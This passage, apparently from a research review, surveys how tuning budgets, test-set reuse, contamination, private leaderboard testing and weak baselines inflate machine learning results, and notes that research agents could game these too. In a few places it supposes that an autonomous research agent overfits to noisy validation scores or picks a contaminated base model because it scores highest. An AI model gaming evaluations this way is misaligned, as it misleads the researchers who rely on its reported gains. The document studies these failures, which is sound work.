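Image generation had a similar problem. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network learns to produce images while another learns to tell them from real ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven versions on four datasets, using the same network architecture throughout and tuning each version by random search. Repeating the work would take nearly seven years on a single graphics processor. With enough tuning and restarts, nearly all the versions produced images of similar measured quality, and none consistently beat an early version, the non-saturating GAN.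 The ranking could change with less tuning, so researchers with different computing budgets could reach different conclusions.

### A score for every tuning budget

If the winner depends on the amount of tuning, readers need more than a single best score. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting a curve that shows how the expected best score changes with the number of settings tried. A researcher trains a model with N randomly chosen settings and records every validation score. For each smaller number n, she then calculates what the best of n settings would score on average. This is the expected maximum again, calculated from the observed scores instead of a bell curve, and it requires no further training.

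Their first example compares logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with a convolutional neural network at grading the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. They tried 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression did better on average when up to about ten settings were tried, and the neural network did better with more. The best scores were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the neural network. One researcher who tried five settings and another who tried fifty could therefore publish opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

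Researchers can also use the curve to estimate how much tuning went into an old result. The team that introduced SciTail, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, concluded that its own graph-based model beat three others. Dodge and colleagues estimated that matching the published scores would take 2 random settings for the simplest baseline and 20 for the team's own model. With a large budget, every model clearly beat its published score, and the best model changed as the budget grew. In another case, they estimated that matching a published result on question answering would take 55 settings and 18 days on a graphics processor, none of which the original paper had mentioned. Such estimates depend on the range of settings searched. The original teams probably tuned by hand, so the figures indicate equivalent effort rather than the actual number of trials.

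Equal numbers of trials do not guarantee a fair comparison. A logistic regression trained in under two seconds and a neural network in 39 seconds, so equal time would allow the logistic regression many more trials. Researchers also know from experience which settings suit a popular method, and nobody can convert that knowledge into a number of trials. Dodge and colleagues note that a method's win is safe to accept if it had the smaller tuning budget. If it had the larger one, either the method or the budget could be responsible.

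Their formula tends to give values that are too low, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. Suppose a researcher has two runs, with scores of 60 and 70, and wants to know what the best of two would score. The formula allows the same run to be drawn twice, so it gives the score of 60 a weight of one quarter and returns 67.5, although the best of these two runs is 70. Tang and colleagues derived an alternative without this bias.

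A research agent's log already contains every score, so producing the curve would take little extra computation. But both versions of the calculation assume that the settings are independent random draws. An agent that hill-climbs chooses each setting based on the last, so a curve made from its log would not show what score to expect from another search with the same budget. The agent's developers would have to rerun the whole search several times, or give the baseline its own search with the same number of trials.

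### When more tuning makes the model worse

An untouched test set gives the chosen model a fair score, but that model can still be a poor choice. If validation scores are noisy, a search may abandon good settings for worse ones that scored higher by chance. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning and measure it as follows.

At each point in a search, the leader is the group of settings with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the current leader's test error minus the lowest test error of any leader so far. To compare tasks, Schneider and colleagues calculate relative overtuning, which is overtuning divided by the largest improvement in test error that any leader achieved over the first settings tried. Suppose the first settings have a test error of 20%, a later leader reaches 15%, and the final leader has 16%. The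 search has lost one of the five percentage points it gained, so relative overtuning is 0.2. If the final leader had a test error of 21%, relative overtuning would be 1.2, and the first settings would have been the better choice.

Schneider and colleagues applied the measure to searches from seven earlier studies, all of which had recorded both validation and test scores. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and 70% had a value below 0.1. About 10% had a value above 1, which means the search ended with worse settings than it began with. These percentages leave out the 38.5% of searches in which tuning hardly improved the test score, because dividing by a tiny improvement gives meaningless values.

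One study found almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches showed some and more than 15% showed severe overtuning. A closer analysis of 14,400 random searches on small datasets, with 500 to 5,000 examples, found several reasons for the difference. Flexible models overtuned more than a simple linear one. Larger datasets and repeated cross-validation both reduced overtuning. Repeated cross-validation uses each part of the data in turn as the validation set and averages the results over several different divisions of the data. Longer searches were more likely to overtune, but the risk levelled off.

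The most relevant comparison for agents is between random search and two programs that use earlier scores to choose the next settings. These programs overtuned slightly more often than random search but by smaller amounts, and one of them found significantly better settings, so adaptive search is not harmful in itself. But the programs only pick values within fixed ranges, while an agent can rewrite the whole training procedure, which gives it many more ways to fit noise.

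### Optimizers for language models

The most detailed recent rerun concerns optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights after each batch of training data. Most developers of large language models use one called AdamW. A faster optimizer would save a great deal of money in the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Eight of the optimizers proposed in recent years were claimed to be twice as fast as AdamW, yet few developers of large models had adopted any of them.

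Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that weak baselines were part of the reason. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters (weights). They trained the models on one to eight times the amount of text given by the "Chinchilla" rule of thumb, which is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They scored each model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens to reach a loss that another optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the other optimizer's speedup is 1.3.

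Tuning every setting at every size would have cost too much, so they worked in three phases.

1. For each optimizer, they began with settings close to those in the paper that proposed it. They changed one hyperparameter at a time and kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no further change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data.
2. They identified the hyperparameters whose best values shifted with scale, and retuned only those for six more combinations.
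3. They fitted a formula to the best values from all twelve combinations and used it to predict good settings for the largest model. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

The baseline was very weak. Many earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer that was no better than a tuned AdamW could therefore have appeared twice as fast.

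Using the same settings for every optimizer is also a mistake, because the best values can differ. AdamW, for example, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.1, and a similar optimizer called Lion with about 0.6. Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training. Doubling the learning rate from its best value erased the lead of one optimizer, Soap, over another, Mars. Comparisons made partway through training could also mislead, because training usually ends with a gradual reduction in the learning rate, during which the loss curves of two optimizers may cross.

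One of the papers that claimed a twofold speedup had tuned the learning rate of its baseline, AdamW. Its optimizer, Sophia, still gave no significant speedup in the rerun on models with fewer than 500 million parameters. Wen and colleagues traced the problem to the program that fed text to the model, which did not fully shuffle the data. This made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it would otherwise have been. More tuning within that shared code would not have revealed the fault.

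After fair tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones were matrix-based, meaning they adjust the weights of a layer jointly, whereas AdamW scales each weight's adjustment separately. Their speedup over AdamW was greatest on the smallest models and fell to about 1.3 times on those with 300 to 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, it was only about 1.1 times, and the matrix-based optimizers no longer improved results on other tasks. The largest model averaged 67.2% across ten benchmarks with AdamW and 67.0% with Muon, a leading matrix-based optimizer.

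Even a speedup of 1.1 may overstate the practical benefit. Wen and colleagues measure speedup in tokens rather than hours, and a step with a matrix-based optimizer can take up to 10% more computation. An overhead close to 10% would cancel the gain. Their fitted curves also predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion parameters, but this extrapolates far beyond the models they trained. The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, still chose a variant of Muon, so at least one team with much at stake judged it worthwhile.

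Another careful rerun, by Semenov and colleagues (2025), reached a different ranking. It also found that some refinements of AdamW bring a real gain, but two of them, Mars and AdEMAMix, outperformed Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy adjustments, and Mars and AdEMAMix are designed to reduce noise. The ranking also depends on the amount of data, since Muon was best at one to four times the Chinchilla amount, but Soap and another matrix-based optimizer overtook it at eight times. Either rerun can therefore establish only which optimizer is best under particular conditions.

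### What fair comparisons left standing

Many advances held up when rerun. Matrix-based optimizers beat a well-tuned AdamW at every model size Wen and colleagues tested, and they were also faster in a separate competition, AlgoPerf. The original Soap paper tuned its baseline independently and claimed a 1.4-times speedup, which was the closest of all the claims to what the rerun measured. A fair comparison was therefore possible from the start, though it produced a smaller claim.

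Research on mathematical reasoning also had clear successes. Hochlehnert and colleagues confirmed that training a model on worked solutions from a stronger model brings large gains. One model trained this way, OpenThinker, improved from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME'24 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME'25. Reinforcement learning also worked well on models that had so far learned only to predict text. On MATH500, a benchmark of 500 problems, a method called Oat-Zero raised one such model from 64.3% to 79.4%, though the model's own makers had reached 82.9% with conventional further training.

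In other cases the progress was real but papers credited the wrong cause. A large LSTM from 2014 had a perplexity of 78.4 on the Penn Treebank, and the tuned LSTM of 2017 reached 58.3 with about the same number of parameters. Word prediction had improved mainly through better tuning and better methods of preventing overfitting, while papers credited new network designs. Agents may also misattribute their gains. Bertran and colleagues found that fresh agents could largely reproduce another agent's tuned results from a 32-token prompt, so the gains were real, but this doesn't show which of the listed choices produced them.

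### Why reruns give no failure rate

The reruns cannot be used to estimate what share of published gains are false, because researchers did not choose their targets at random. They tend to rerun work that they already doubt or that many others rely on. Wen and colleagues picked widely used and recently proposed optimizers, and Melis and colleagues picked designs with record scores, which are especially likely to include some luck because of the selection effect. A rerun that overturns a famous result may also be easier to publish than one that confirms it.

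Other pressures work in the opposite direction, since a rerun usually needs public code, data or finished models, and researchers who share these may be more careful than those who don't. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues came closest to an unbiased selection because they took every relevant paper from four conference series. But they could test only seven of the 18, and nobody knows how the other eleven would have fared. Even if the seven were a random sample, six failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 42% to over 99%, and that rate would apply only to neural recommenders of those years.

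The definition of failure also differs between studies. In one, a neural method fails if a simpler one often beats it. In another, a model fails if its lead over its starting point is not statistically significant. An optimizer that is 1.3 times as fast as AdamW instead of twice as fast has partly succeeded. People who rerun experiments also make choices, and someone trying to show that a baseline is underrated has a reason to tune it especially hard. Still, the reruns show that each of these mechanisms can produce a publishable gain on its own, and that competent research teams have repeatedly failed to notice when this happened.

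## New test sets for heavily used benchmarks

Researchers can also test already trained models on new data, whereas the reruns kept the test data and changed the seeds or the tuning. If years of reuse have fitted models to the quirks of one test set, their gains should shrink on new data of the same kind. Researchers have done this for some of the field's most heavily used benchmarks, and most of the gains remained. This is the strongest evidence against the prediction that research agents will bring back benchmark overfitting.

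### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years, often tuning hyperparameters on the test images. CIFAR-10 was the second most common dataset at a leading conference in 2017, according to *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018).

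The team followed the original procedures as closely as it could.

1. It took new images from the original sources. For CIFAR-10 this was a larger collection called Tiny Images, and for ImageNet it was the photo-sharing site Flickr, restricted to uploads from a similar period.
2. It had people check the labels. Two of the researchers did this for CIFAR-10, as paid students had done originally. For ImageNet, at least ten online workers looked at each image in a grid of 48 and picked out the ones that showed a given class. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency.
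3. It chose ten ImageNet photographs per class so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

The new sets contained 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues then tested published models from a decade of research, including these:

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 |
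| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 |

Every model was less accurate on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed on either benchmark.

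### Why a straight line counts against overfitting

Three things could have lowered the scores. The new sample might be unlucky, but with 10,000 images bad luck accounts for about one point at most. The models might have adapted to the old test images, which Recht and colleagues call the adaptivity gap. Or the new images might be harder, which they call the distribution gap.

A single model's score cannot separate the last two, but a series of models can. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so they should have adapted to them more. Their scores on the old images would then keep rising while their scores on the new ones levelled off. Instead, the results lay close to two straight lines, with accuracy in percent:

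CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

Both slopes were above 1, whereas a slope below 1 would mean that part of each gain had failed to transfer. CIFAR-10 has probably had more tuning than ImageNet because it takes less compute to use, but it showed no more sign of overfitting.

The slope is as high as 1.69 because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, which leaves strong models less room to differ on the easier old images than on the harder new ones. It does not mean that researchers had understated their progress. Between ResNet-110 and the best CIFAR-10 model, errors fell by 75% on the old images and by 70% on the new ones. Recht and colleagues got a better fit on a scale that stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the improvement was nearly the same on the old images (0.63 units) as on the new ones (0.65).

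This test would not detect adaptive overfitting if reuse inflated every model's score by the same few points, because the line would shift down without becoming flatter. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, though it would not change the models' rankings.

### A selection effect among the photographs

The size of the drop depended heavily on which photographs the team chose. When the team used only images that at least 70% of workers had picked, the average ImageNet drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. When it used the most frequently picked images in each class, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. All three versions came from the same Flickr pool and had correct labels.

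*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching in step 3 had made the new images harder than intended. Suppose eight of ten workers pick a Flickr photograph. With so few workers, its true selection frequency could be higher or lower than 80%. Most Flickr candidates are poor examples of their class, so a high score is more likely to be luck. An ImageNet photograph with the same score has passed an earlier check, so its true frequency is probably higher. Matching by score therefore tends to pair a clearer ImageNet photograph with a less clear Flickr one, through the same selection effect that occurs with training runs.

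Engstrom and colleagues showed every image to 40 new workers. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Using five workers per image instead of ten in Recht and colleagues' data widened the accuracy gap from 12 points to 14, as this explanation predicts. After a statistical correction, the average accuracy drop on ImageNet was 3.6 ± 1.5 points instead of 11.7.

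The correction also lowered the slope to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. The ImageNet result therefore no longer shows that gains were larger on the new images, but it is still consistent with gains transferring in full. At the lower end of the margin, about 8% of each gain would have been lost. The remaining 3.6 points might come from overfitting that affects all models equally, other differences between the images, or further bias in the workers' judgments.

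### Public and final scores on Kaggle

A rebuilt test set always differs somewhat from the old one. Kaggle contests normally avoid this problem because the host splits one test set at random between the public ranking and the final, private one, and entrants don't know which examples count towards which. Any systematic gap between the two scores then points to overfitting. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues used this design to study 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

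Of these contests, 34 used accuracy as the score, and in all but one of them the public and private scores were nearly equal. Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top tenth of submissions by public score, where they expected the most overfitting. In two of the four largest contests, these submissions also had nearly equal public and private scores. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, the public scores were about one point higher than the private ones. A speech recognition contest received 24,263 submissions on a public set of only 3,171 examples, so the worst-case bound gave no guarantee against overfitting. Even so, its leading entries tended to score slightly higher on the private set.

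A stricter test found some signs of overfitting. The researchers calculated how often a random split of the test set would produce score gaps as large as those they observed. Large gaps were usually more common than chance predicted, especially among the top tenth of submissions, and least common among teams' first submissions. Overfitting would produce this pattern. But many entrants probably used the same software, so chance may have shifted their models' scores in the same direction, and on very large test sets even a trivial gap is statistically significant.

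Five accuracy contests had large average gaps, and all five had unusual test data. One used brain recordings from seven people and put different people in the public and private parts. Another split robot sensor readings in a way that wasn't fully random. In the other three, the public or private part had between 90 and 209 examples. The study's appendices also describe a cancer contest that needed a second test set because a team found the test labels on a public website.

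Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. Many language model benchmarks, such as AIME'24, are far smaller. In more recent Kaggle data, reported in *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), public and private scores also generally move together, though with considerable variation.

The meta-analysis compares scores and doesn't examine changes in rank. When hundreds of entries are nearly tied, a little noise can reorder them without any overfitting, so the public leader may well not be the best entry. Kaggle entrants also know that the private score decides the contest, so they have reason to distrust small gains in the public score. An agent rewarded directly for its validation score has no such reason unless its developers provide one.

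### Why people overfitted so little

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why the worst case did not occur. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, by Mania and colleagues, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%.

Similarity among models limits overfitting because test-set luck that helps one model also helps the others. Suppose two equally accurate models are tested on 50,000 images, the size of ImageNet's usual test set. If one is right and the other wrong on 15% of the images, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.17 points. If that happens on 38%, the standard deviation is 0.28. A researcher who picks the best scorer from a group of similar models therefore gains less from luck. Mania and colleagues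 calculate that similarity lets researchers test about four times as many models on ImageNet before any score is likely to be off by a point. The calculation assumes the models are chosen in advance, but Mania and colleagues also prove that enough similarity helps when earlier scores guide the choice.

Overfitting to a test set is also harder when there are more classes. The coin-flip attack on a leaderboard works quickly with two classes, but with 1,000, nearly all random guesses are wrong, so each score gives little information about the correct labels. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the number of submissions needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Their best attack on ImageNet started from a good model and tried to work out which of its two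 most likely labels was correct for each image. After 5,000 submissions, it had inflated the score by only about 3 points.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Kaggle contests with only two classes, such as dogs and cats, also showed little overfitting. Researchers may also behave as the Ladder mechanism requires, taking notice only of clear improvements. Bertran and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that successful methods can be described briefly. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and Recht and colleagues found little in their results to favour one over another.

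Some of this protection would extend to agents. The number of classes is a property of the benchmark, so it limits overfitting no matter who submits the models. How similar the models are depends on what the agents propose. Copies of one language model may suggest much the same ideas, as happened when Si and colleagues trained on the score. But an agent with a large budget and freedom to rewrite everything could produce more varied models than people do.

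### When the test questions are in the training data

Language models learn from text collected across the internet, which can include benchmark questions and their answers. This form of data leakage, called contamination, can inflate a score even if nobody uses that score to choose the next experiment.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for it by imitating GSM8k, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They had people write 1,205 new problems without help from a language model, matching GSM8k's problems in number of steps and size of answers. They called the new set GSM1k and kept it private.

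They also checked that the new problems were no harder than the old ones. People who tried to pick out the one new problem from among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models from before GSM8k's release did about equally well on both sets.

In 2024, some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse on GSM1k, while the most capable models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Even the overfitted models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on the new problems, which suggests that their developers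 had been trying to raise their leaderboard rank.

Memorized questions explain only part of the drop in scores. Models that assigned a higher probability to the wording of the GSM8k test problems tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models assigned the test problems a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models had seen a few GSM8k problems in training and showed almost no overfitting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data resembling the benchmark, or used benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) similarly compares the whole field's use of a popular benchmark to select methods with repeatedly using a validation set.

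Contamination can do more damage to a ranking than the reuse of ImageNet did, because some models may have seen the answers while others have not. Recent studies disagree about how often contamination changes rankings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that scores fell significantly when researchers reworded benchmark questions, but rankings stayed fairly stable. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a comparison of 47 public models' answers to original and paraphrased questions. It distinguishes inflation shared by all models, which does not change the ranking, from inflation that favours some of them.

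*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found a much larger effect on 208 questions about events with known outcomes. Models did better on events that had been decided before their training data ended. On the 94 questions without this problem, the models' ranking had a correlation of just 0.53 with their ranking on the full set. Claude Opus fell from 2nd place to 9th, and the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from 14th to 6th. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a score based on 94 questions has a standard error of about five points. But exposure to the outcomes in training is a plausible cause, because training data ends at different dates for different models.

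*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested base models, which have completed only the first and longest stage of training, on 20 benchmarks. Some models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for those items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the ranking. That penalty may be too harsh, since a model might have solved some of the questions anyway. Still, a research agent that starts from a public base model could inherit leaked answers, and one that compares several base models could choose the most contaminated model because it scores highest.

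One defence is to keep replacing the questions. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly add recently published questions and programming problems. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) instead measures how well models predict text of different ages, including text published after the models were released. It cautions that a recent publication date does not guarantee a clean test, and a newly published question may copy an old one.

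New questions of the same kind also can't reveal whether scores are inflated by overtraining on that kind of task. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes this overtraining from contamination. A model trained on thousands of school arithmetic problems may do equally well on GSM8k and GSM1k, but its score would still overstate its general ability to reason.

### Large differences and small gains

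New test sets are best at checking large differences between models. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, and over that range, models that did better on the original images clearly did better on the new ones. Individual papers often claim much smaller gains. PNASNet led a similar model, NASNet, by 0.4 points on the original images, but both scored 72.2% on the new ones, where NASNet ranked first and PNASNet third.

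The original lead may still have been real. In the average pair of models that Mania and colleagues studied, one model was right and the other wrong on 15% of the images. At that rate, the difference between two models' scores on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a real lead of 0.4 points could easily disappear on a new test set of that size. Researchers would need about 37,500 new images for such a lead to equal two standard errors.

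A new test set also cannot show whether a model's lead comes from the cause its paper claims. Researchers test finished models, so a lead that came from unequal tuning will persist on new photographs even if the new design contributed nothing. ImageNet rankings could therefore transfer well in the same years that reruns of language models and recommender systems exposed weak baselines. If an agent's gain holds on new data, the agent has probably not overfitted its benchmark, but only a rerun with equal tuning can establish that its method is better.

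## Audits of papers and leaderboards, and surveys of researchers

Reruns and new test sets take months and cover few results. Researchers can check many more by reading leaderboard histories, published papers and authors' answers to questionnaires. Such audits come closer than reruns to showing how common a bad practice is, but they can only find what somebody recorded.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

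Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, became the most influential public ranking of language models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operator converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each language model i has a strength πᵢ and beats model j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them. The method assumes that the published votes are a fair sample of each model's performance, which is false if a company tests several versions and publishes only the best.

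Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about 2 million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and identified the companies behind the anonymous models. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10. Meta's total was 43 with the Arena's separate ranking for image tasks included. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories. Companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped, and the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one customers could use.

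Singh and colleagues simulated how testing several variants of a model and publishing the best one affects scores and ranks. In the main text, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, but a summary in the same paper gives an increase of about 100 points for 10 variants. They also simulated two competing companies. The one whose models were slightly weaker on average overtook the other when it published the best of several variants and its rival submitted only one.

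They then tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. That gap was within the margin of error, which was about 20 points for each copy, but a company that published only the higher score would move ahead of those four models by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

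Private testing also gives a company more of the visitors' requests, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model on different mixtures of data and compared their answers with a Llama model's on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena requests on which a language model judges the answers. The share of comparisons won rose from 23.5% with no Arena data in the training mixture to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the gain was specific to Arena-style requests.

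### The operator's reply and the current rules

Most of the researchers behind the audit worked for Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of what they wrote. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants' scores differ, which Singh and colleagues chose themselves. By LMArena's calculation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds only about 11 points, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in. LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It wrote that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for.

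The formula for the best of k runs supports LMArena's figure for luck alone. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. With error margins as wide as those in the Aya experiment, the best of 27 would score about 21 points too high. For 20 variants to add 50 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. Voting noise would produce a smaller spread, so most of a gain that large would have to come from real differences between the variants.

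LMArena regards a gain from testing several versions as legitimate because the leaderboard has helped the company find its best model. It has, but the gain doesn't show that the company's methods are better than those of a rival that tested only one version. New votes also won't remove the advantage of a model whose style Arena visitors happen to like.

The operator, now called Arena, has since changed some rules, but its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. If a developer later releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and a log of changes to its methods. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by banning the withdrawal of scores and setting a public limit of, for example,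 three variants at a time. Arena's rule on preliminary scores reduces the effect of lucky votes, but outsiders still can't tell how many variants a company tried.

### Baidu's extra submissions

In an earlier case, a team from the Chinese company Baidu clearly broke the rules of the ImageNet contest. The organizers kept the test labels secret and let each team submit results to their server twice a week. ImageNet (2015) announced that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between November 2014 and May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. In one five-day period, the team submitted more than 40 times.

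The organizers said this mattered because the team could pick the best of many nearly identical models by test score and could use test scores to decide what to work on next. They called the first advantage small but potentially significant. A rough calculation supports this. If 200 equally good models resembled one another as much as published ImageNet models do, the best would gain about 0.3 points by luck on 50,000 images. The organizers asked the team to stay away for 12 months. Its leader, Ren Wu, apologized for what he called a mistake, and Baidu dismissed him after an inquiry. Wu told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless.

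Baidu's team needed extra accounts because the server limited how much the team could learn from the test set. A research agent with its own copy of the test labels has no such limit unless its developers add one.

### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

Leaderboard audits cover a few prominent companies. For ordinary papers, the most careful count comes from a branch of computational physics. Engineers use partial differential equations to describe how fluids move, and programs called numerical solvers have long approximated the solutions. Many recent papers train neural networks to approximate them faster.

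McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two conditions for a fair comparison between a neural network and a numerical solver. The two must be equally accurate or take equal time, and the solver must be an efficient one for that equation. The first condition matters because any solver runs faster, potentially many times faster, on a coarser grid, but its answer is less precise. If a researcher times a rough neural answer against a very precise solver, much of the speedup may come from the lost precision.

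McGreivy and Hakim tried to find every relevant paper available by April 2023. They searched the publication lists of 258 researchers, followed citations of two central papers, and found 358 candidates. Of these, 82 compared the speed of a neural method with that of a standard solver for a fluid-related equation, and 76 of those claimed that the neural method was faster. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 were fair, and 2 were doubtful. Papers with weak baselines tended to claim larger speedups.

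These are the judgments of two specialists, McGreivy and Hakim, who tried to be fair by passing papers when they were unsure and emailing every paper's authors. They received 15 replies about 23 papers. Six of the replies disagreed with them, and they changed six entries in their table. A method that was tested against a weak baseline can still be useful. When McGreivy and Hakim reran ten comparisons against stronger solvers, the neural method still won three. One of the winners, the Fourier neural operator, was 7 times as fast as the better baseline, though its inventors had claimed a speedup of up to 1,000 times.

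They also looked for unreported negative results. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 reported only positive results, 12 reported both positive and negative results, and none reported only negative results. To see how papers treat a method that loses to standard solvers, they examined 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique that specialists know to be much slower than those solvers on these problems. Only 7 of the 60 compared the technique's speed with a solver's anywhere in the paper. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard solver, 61 said so in the abstract.

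The contrast between those two groups is harder to interpret than it looks, because McGreivy and Hakim included the 76 only if they reported a speed comparison. The 7 out of 60 is still informative by itself. The researchers had run a standard solver to check their method's accuracy, so they must have noticed how slow the method was, and most did not report it.

One cause doesn't fully apply to agents. McGreivy and Hakim think many machine learning researchers didn't know which solver was best for a given equation. A language model that has read the numerical literature may know more about this than they did, but that knowledge doesn't help if the agent has no reason to use the best baseline.

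### Leakage across the sciences

The widest count of data leakage comes from fields that use machine learning as a tool, such as medicine and political science. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, which had found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, the list had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*.

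Kapoor and Narayanan sort the errors into eight types. Four come from failing to keep training and test data apart:

- using no separate test set;
- processing both sets together;
- choosing the input variables with the help of test data;
- leaving duplicates in both sets.

Another kind of leakage is giving the model information it shouldn't have, as when researchers predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. In the other three kinds, the test data don't match the scientific claim. A researcher may test the model on events that happened before those in the training data, test it on the same patients it learned from, or leave hard cases out of the test data.

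The totals don't give a failure rate. Different fields use different names for the same error, so Kapoor and Narayanan couldn't search systematically, and they present their count as a lower bound. Of the 41 reviews on the longer list, 20 state how many papers they examined. Those 20 found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%, but the share ranged from 15% in one review of brain imaging to 100% in two small reviews. One review of legal research accounted for 156 of the 560. As with reruns, researchers may also choose to review fields where they already suspect a problem.

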